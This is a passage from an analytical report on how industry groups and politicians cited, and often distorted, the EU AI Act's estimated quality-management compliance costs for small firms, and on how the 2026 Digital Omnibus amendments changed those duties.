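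CDI took up this question in December in a second report, *More Than Meets The AI*, which Mueller wrote with Mikołaj Barczentewicz, a law lecturer at the University of Surrey (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021). They argued that the Commission was thinking only of existing companies, although the promise of AI lay in the new companies it could create. This is a reasonable criticism of the Impact Assessment, but they directed it at the support study, which they said looked only at costs to existing businesses. The study has a set of estimates for firms without a QMS, and they had just quoted its warning about new entrants.

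They also reworded the claim so that the cost of up to €400,000 applied to companies that wanted to build a high-risk tool and had no QMS in place. This corrected two of the faults in the July version. But they wrote in the next sentence that "building or buying" such tools would probably cease to be an option for small organisations, which again included deployers. For the €400,000, they cited Mueller's July report instead of the support study, and that report describes a business of up to 50 employees, not the 100 in the original estimate.

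## How the number was used from 2022 to 2026, and how the law changed

In 2021 CDI put the cost for a small business at "up to €400,000". A year later Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, presented that maximum as a minimum. He wrote in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* that setting up a QMS was a one-off cost of "at least €400,000". He asked the two committees handling the law to have Parliament's impact assessment unit redo the Commission's work.

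No figure in the support study fits that wording. The study puts the cost of setting up the QMS itself at €80,100 to €160,100. Even the €401,450 that CDI's number is based on, which also covers audits and a year of running costs, is a maximum.

Voss also repeated the claim that the cost would cut profits by 40%. Mueller had calculated the 40% for a business with a turnover of €10 million, the EU's ceiling for a small enterprise. Voss presented €10 million as the turnover of the average European SME. The Impact Assessment put the average SME's yearly value added at €174,000, so its turnover must be far below €10 million.

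Other parts of the request were sounder. Voss cited the support study directly and quoted its warnings about new entrants accurately. He asked why the cost estimates excluded outside legal advice, and he was right that Renda and colleagues had not counted it. He also asked about firms that might give up on AI because of the expense, an effect that no estimate of compliance costs captures.

### DIGITALEUROPE's €319,000

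DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels trade association for the technology industry, used a better starting point, the study's first-year estimate of €216,000 to €319,000 for a firm of 50 people without a quality management system.

DIGITALEUROPE first used the estimate in December 2022, in *The AI Act* (2022), a statement to the EU's member states. It wrote that, according to "some estimates", an SME with 50 employees could pay "well over €300,000" to put one AI-enabled product on the market. A footnote cited the correct page of the support study. But the sentence omitted that the estimate applied only to high-risk products from firms without a quality management system, and it used only the top of the range.

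DIGITALEUROPE then tried to collect its own evidence for *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023). The research company Savanta interviewed nine start-ups and SMEs in March and April 2023, all nominees for DIGITALEUROPE's award for promising young companies. All nine expected extra costs. Most expected to pay for overheads, such as a quality manager, and certification fees, which are also large items in the support study. None could say how much they would pay, because the law was not final and the technical standards did not exist. Some thought the biggest cost would be staff time taken away from product development. The support study counts staff time only at its wage cost, so its estimate would leave out most of that loss.

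In June 2023, DIGITALEUROPE concluded that nobody could yet calculate the full cost. That November, as negotiators were finishing the AI Act, it used the old estimate again in *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a statement with 33 signatories. The sentence is almost the same as the previous year's, except that "some estimates" has become "the Commission's own data". The Commission had commissioned the study but did not vouch for its data. The ITPro article *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"* simplified the claim further, giving the cost as around €300,000 for any small or medium-sized business and the source as "data compiled by the European Commission".

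The number appeared again in March 2026, when the EU was negotiating amendments to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), 48 associations wrote that an SME developing a high-risk system could face up to €319,000 in initial costs, plus up to €150,000 a year after that. This version restored the words "high-risk" and "up to", but it left out the firm's size of 50 employees and still did not mention that the estimate was for a firm without a QMS.

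The €319,000 includes €71,400 of yearly costs, so the one-off part is about €247,000. If "initial" means the first year, the associations' number is correct as a maximum, but the yearly cost after that should be €71,400, less than half of what they wrote. Over five years, the total for a firm of 50 people is about €605,000 using the study's upper estimate and €919,000 using the associations' numbers.

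Their footnote also wrongly attributes the €319,000 to "the Commission's original impact assessment", where the highest total for an average system is €14,500. A Commission official had complained about the same mix-up in 2021, and DIGITALEUROPE itself had cited the support study correctly in 2022 and 2023.

A day after the joint statement, the association's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, published *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which cited the right study but changed the number's meaning. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) put the initial cost for a company with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000, so the top of the study's range became the bottom of hers. Voss had made the same change to CDI's figure. Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* then reported the range as DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate.

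Bonefeld-Dahl applied the range to makers of machines, medical devices and radio equipment, who already have to follow strict product safety laws. It is the wrong estimate for medical device makers in particular, because they normally already have a QMS. The study's figure for a 50-person firm that only upgrades its QMS is €159,000 to €202,000. COCIR, whose members make medical equipment, signed the joint statement. It is one of the two trade associations for which Cobbaert had represented industry at the Commission.

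The €31 billion in the article's headline matches CDI's five-year estimate from 2021, but the text doesn't explain it. In the article, Bonefeld-Dahl gives an estimate of €3.3 billion a year for the AI Act, or €16.5 billion over five years.

She also described a manufacturer that had dropped an AI project after looking at the law's requirements. Animals kept setting off the light barriers that protect people from its machines, which stopped production at night, so it had developed a camera that could tell people from other objects. The case is anonymous and so hard to check, but it is the kind of loss Voss had asked about. The requirements she listed included technical documentation, evidence on bias, and security testing, but not a QMS.

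### Intellera's model and the €150,000

In the joint statement, DIGITALEUROPE and its partners credited the €150,000 a year to the "Commission's own analysis", but their footnote gives sources only for the €319,000 and the €600,000. Bonefeld-Dahl gave no source for the €150,000. The closest match is in *The AI Act*, a November 2022 paper by the Italian consultancy Intellera. In it, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues estimated that an SME would pay €146,400 a year for software to manage its data, its AI systems and its quality procedures. That rounds up to €150,000, though the match could be a coincidence.

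If the number did come from there, it has two problems. Intellera's model company has 150 employees, three times as many as the firm in Bonefeld-Dahl's example. Almost half of the €146,400 is the support study's €71,400, which the €319,000 already includes.

Pellegrino and colleagues also misread the €71,400 as the yearly fee for a QMS software platform. In the support study, it covers the cost of an employee and an audit.

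Their paper is still useful because it shows how much an estimate depends on the method. They modelled a single company, a provider with €23.2 million in revenue that spends about 15% of it on research and development (R&D), and discussed the model with several SMEs. They then calculated its costs in four ways:

| Method | Total cost (€) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Every €170,000 of revenue counts as one AI system | 3,977,779 | 17.3% |
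| Every €170,000 of R&D spending counts as one AI system | 610,947 | 2.7% |
| Software fees, compliance work and one conformity assessment | 301,200 | 1.3% |
| The same, with help from publicly funded innovation hubs | 229,444 | 1.0% |

The first method estimates that the company has about 136 AI systems, treats them all as high-risk, and applies the support study's cost of €29,277 to each. A company of 150 people is unlikely to have that many. Using R&D spending instead of revenue reduces the estimate to about 20 systems. CDI's €31 billion figure came from the same kind of calculation as the first method, applied to the whole market.

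Pellegrino and colleagues considered the third method more realistic. It adds €138,000 for compliance work and €16,800 for having a notified body examine a product to the €146,400 for software. The €138,000 is 4% of the company's R&D spending, the midpoint of a 2% to 6% range that they based on evidence they had collected but did not publish in detail. The full range would give a total of about €232,000 to €370,000. The fourth method assumes that the hubs would do all of the record-keeping and half of the work on information for users, free of charge.

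The €301,200 is a yearly cost that leaves out the one-off cost of setting everything up, which is most of the support study's estimate. It also leaves out risk management, which the AI Act requires. The two estimates therefore don't confirm each other, even though both come to around €300,000.

### The €600,000

DIGITALEUROPE and its partners cited a German study from March 2025 for the upper end of their range. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that build AI applications, including the French model developer Mistral and the German defence company Helsing. They asked how companies, especially start-ups and SMEs, were preparing for the AI Act's technical standards.

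The interviews give more direct evidence from companies than anything in the support study, which relied mainly on one expert. But the high-risk duties did not apply yet and most of the standards were unfinished, so the companies could only report what they expected to pay. The researchers also had interests on both sides. Kilian is on the board of the German AI Association, which represents companies that would bear the costs, and runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems. Ebel also works at CertifAI.

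Kilian and colleagues described the costs as annual. *Making digital regulation work*, a post on the OECD's AI website about their study, gives about €200,000 a year as the starting point for SMEs. The industry statement changed this annual figure into an initial cost of €600,000.

The associations did not publish the calculation, but their footnotes suggest two possibilities. Bonefeld-Dahl listed €300,000 a year to operate, over €200,000 to get certified and €100,000 for staff, which add up to €600,000. However, the €300,000 may be the sum of the other two amounts, in which case she counted those two twice.

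In the joint statement, DIGITALEUROPE described the €600,000 as including costs that the 2021 estimate did not fully capture, namely certification, compliance staff and management time. This suggests a different calculation, in which adding €200,000 and €100,000 to €319,000 gives €619,000. That would also count some costs twice, because the €319,000 already covers auditors, a notified body's review and a full-time employee. Under either calculation, the initial cost includes a salary that a company pays every year.

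The €200,000 for certification also seems high compared with published prices. At the daily rate the certification company BSI listed in 2025, it would pay for more than 80 days of QMS auditing. A company that needed certificates under several laws might spend that much, but only part of the bill would be for the AI Act.

According to the joint statement, a cost of €600,000 would reduce an SME's profits by 30% to 40%. That range fits the older numbers better. Mueller's 40% was based on a profit of €1 million, and €600,000 would be 60% of that.

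### The QMS duty after the Digital Omnibus

The amendments the associations lobbied over became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026. It keeps the QMS duty and makes it lighter for smaller companies, though by how much is still unclear.

Article 17 of the AI Act still has thirteen headings. Its proportionality clause now applies "in particular" to SMEs, start-ups and small mid-caps (companies that have just outgrown the SME category). The clause already applied to companies of every size, so this changes the emphasis more than the rule. The clause still contains no numbers. Providers of any size must keep to "the degree of rigour and the level of protection required" for their systems to comply.

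The change to Article 63 matters more. Under the 2024 law, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, could meet some parts of the QMS duty in a simplified way. Now all SMEs can, which includes firms with up to 249 employees, subject to limits on turnover and assets. The 100-person firm with the ranking software would probably qualify.

An SME can use the simplified rules only if it has no partner or linked enterprises. This roughly means that no other company owns 25% or more of it and that it owns no such stake in another company. The EU's definition makes exceptions for some investors, including venture capital funds, but a start-up in which a large manufacturer holds 30% would have to set up a full QMS.

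The savings from a simplified QMS depend on which elements the Commission's guidelines allow a company to simplify. The Commission has to write these guidelines, but Article 63 sets no deadline. In the 2021 estimate, the simplification would mainly affect the €80,100 to €160,100 for setting up the QMS. If it reduced that cost by a quarter, for instance, a firm of 100 people would save €20,000 to €40,000. Simplification could also reduce the need for a full-time employee, which matters more over several years, but the guidelines may not allow that.

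SMEs and small mid-caps can also save on product documentation, because they may use a simplified form that notified bodies have to accept. The support study estimated the cost of this documentation at €10,000 to €30,000.

The associations had asked for a bigger change, moving products under existing safety laws from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Almost none of the AI Act's rules apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the EU adds AI requirements to the law for each type of product. EU legislators moved only machinery. The QMS requirement may still return for machinery, because the Commission has to add requirements to the machinery law that reflect several parts of the AI Act, including Article 17.

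Medical devices stayed in Section A. Their makers can build the AI Act's requirements into their existing QMS, and the Commission must publish guidelines on this by 1 August 2027. The Commission can also limit the duties under Article 17 where another law offers at least the same protection. But legislators added a sentence to Article 43, which they called a technical correction, making assessment of the AI Act's QMS part of the conformity assessment for these products. This makes the audit costs in the support study harder for a medical device company to dismiss.

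A different change helped many makers of radio equipment. A product no longer counts as high-risk under the product rules if it needs an outside check only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with other radio signals.

### Start dates and the missing standard

The high-risk duties, including the QMS, were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so the maker of the ranking software has until December 2027.

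A firm may have longer to comply for software it already sells. The duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the start date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A firm that sells its current version before December 2027 and makes only small changes could therefore put off the cost of a QMS. A firm that enters the market in 2028 could not, which gives existing companies another advantage over the newcomers Mueller was worried about. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

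Legislators justified postponing the duties largely by the lack of standards, a reason they were still giving in July 2026. The European standard for quality management, prEN 18286, was still a draft in April 2026, according to VDE.

The final text matters for the cost estimate because Cobbaert had priced a QMS for medical devices and had no AI standard to work from. A detailed standard could save a small company from working out what Article 17 requires, but it could also add work the company would not otherwise have done. Kilian and colleagues found that companies needed at least 12 months to implement the standards and would have had about six under the original timetable.

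Few companies have actual costs to report, since the duties are still a year or more away. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets*, a German study that classifies AI systems by risk, calls for more research on compliance costs and a reassessment of the assumed share of high-risk systems. Some companies have probably started on a QMS early, but their spending reflects a draft standard and, for SMEs, simplified rules that the Commission has yet to specify.
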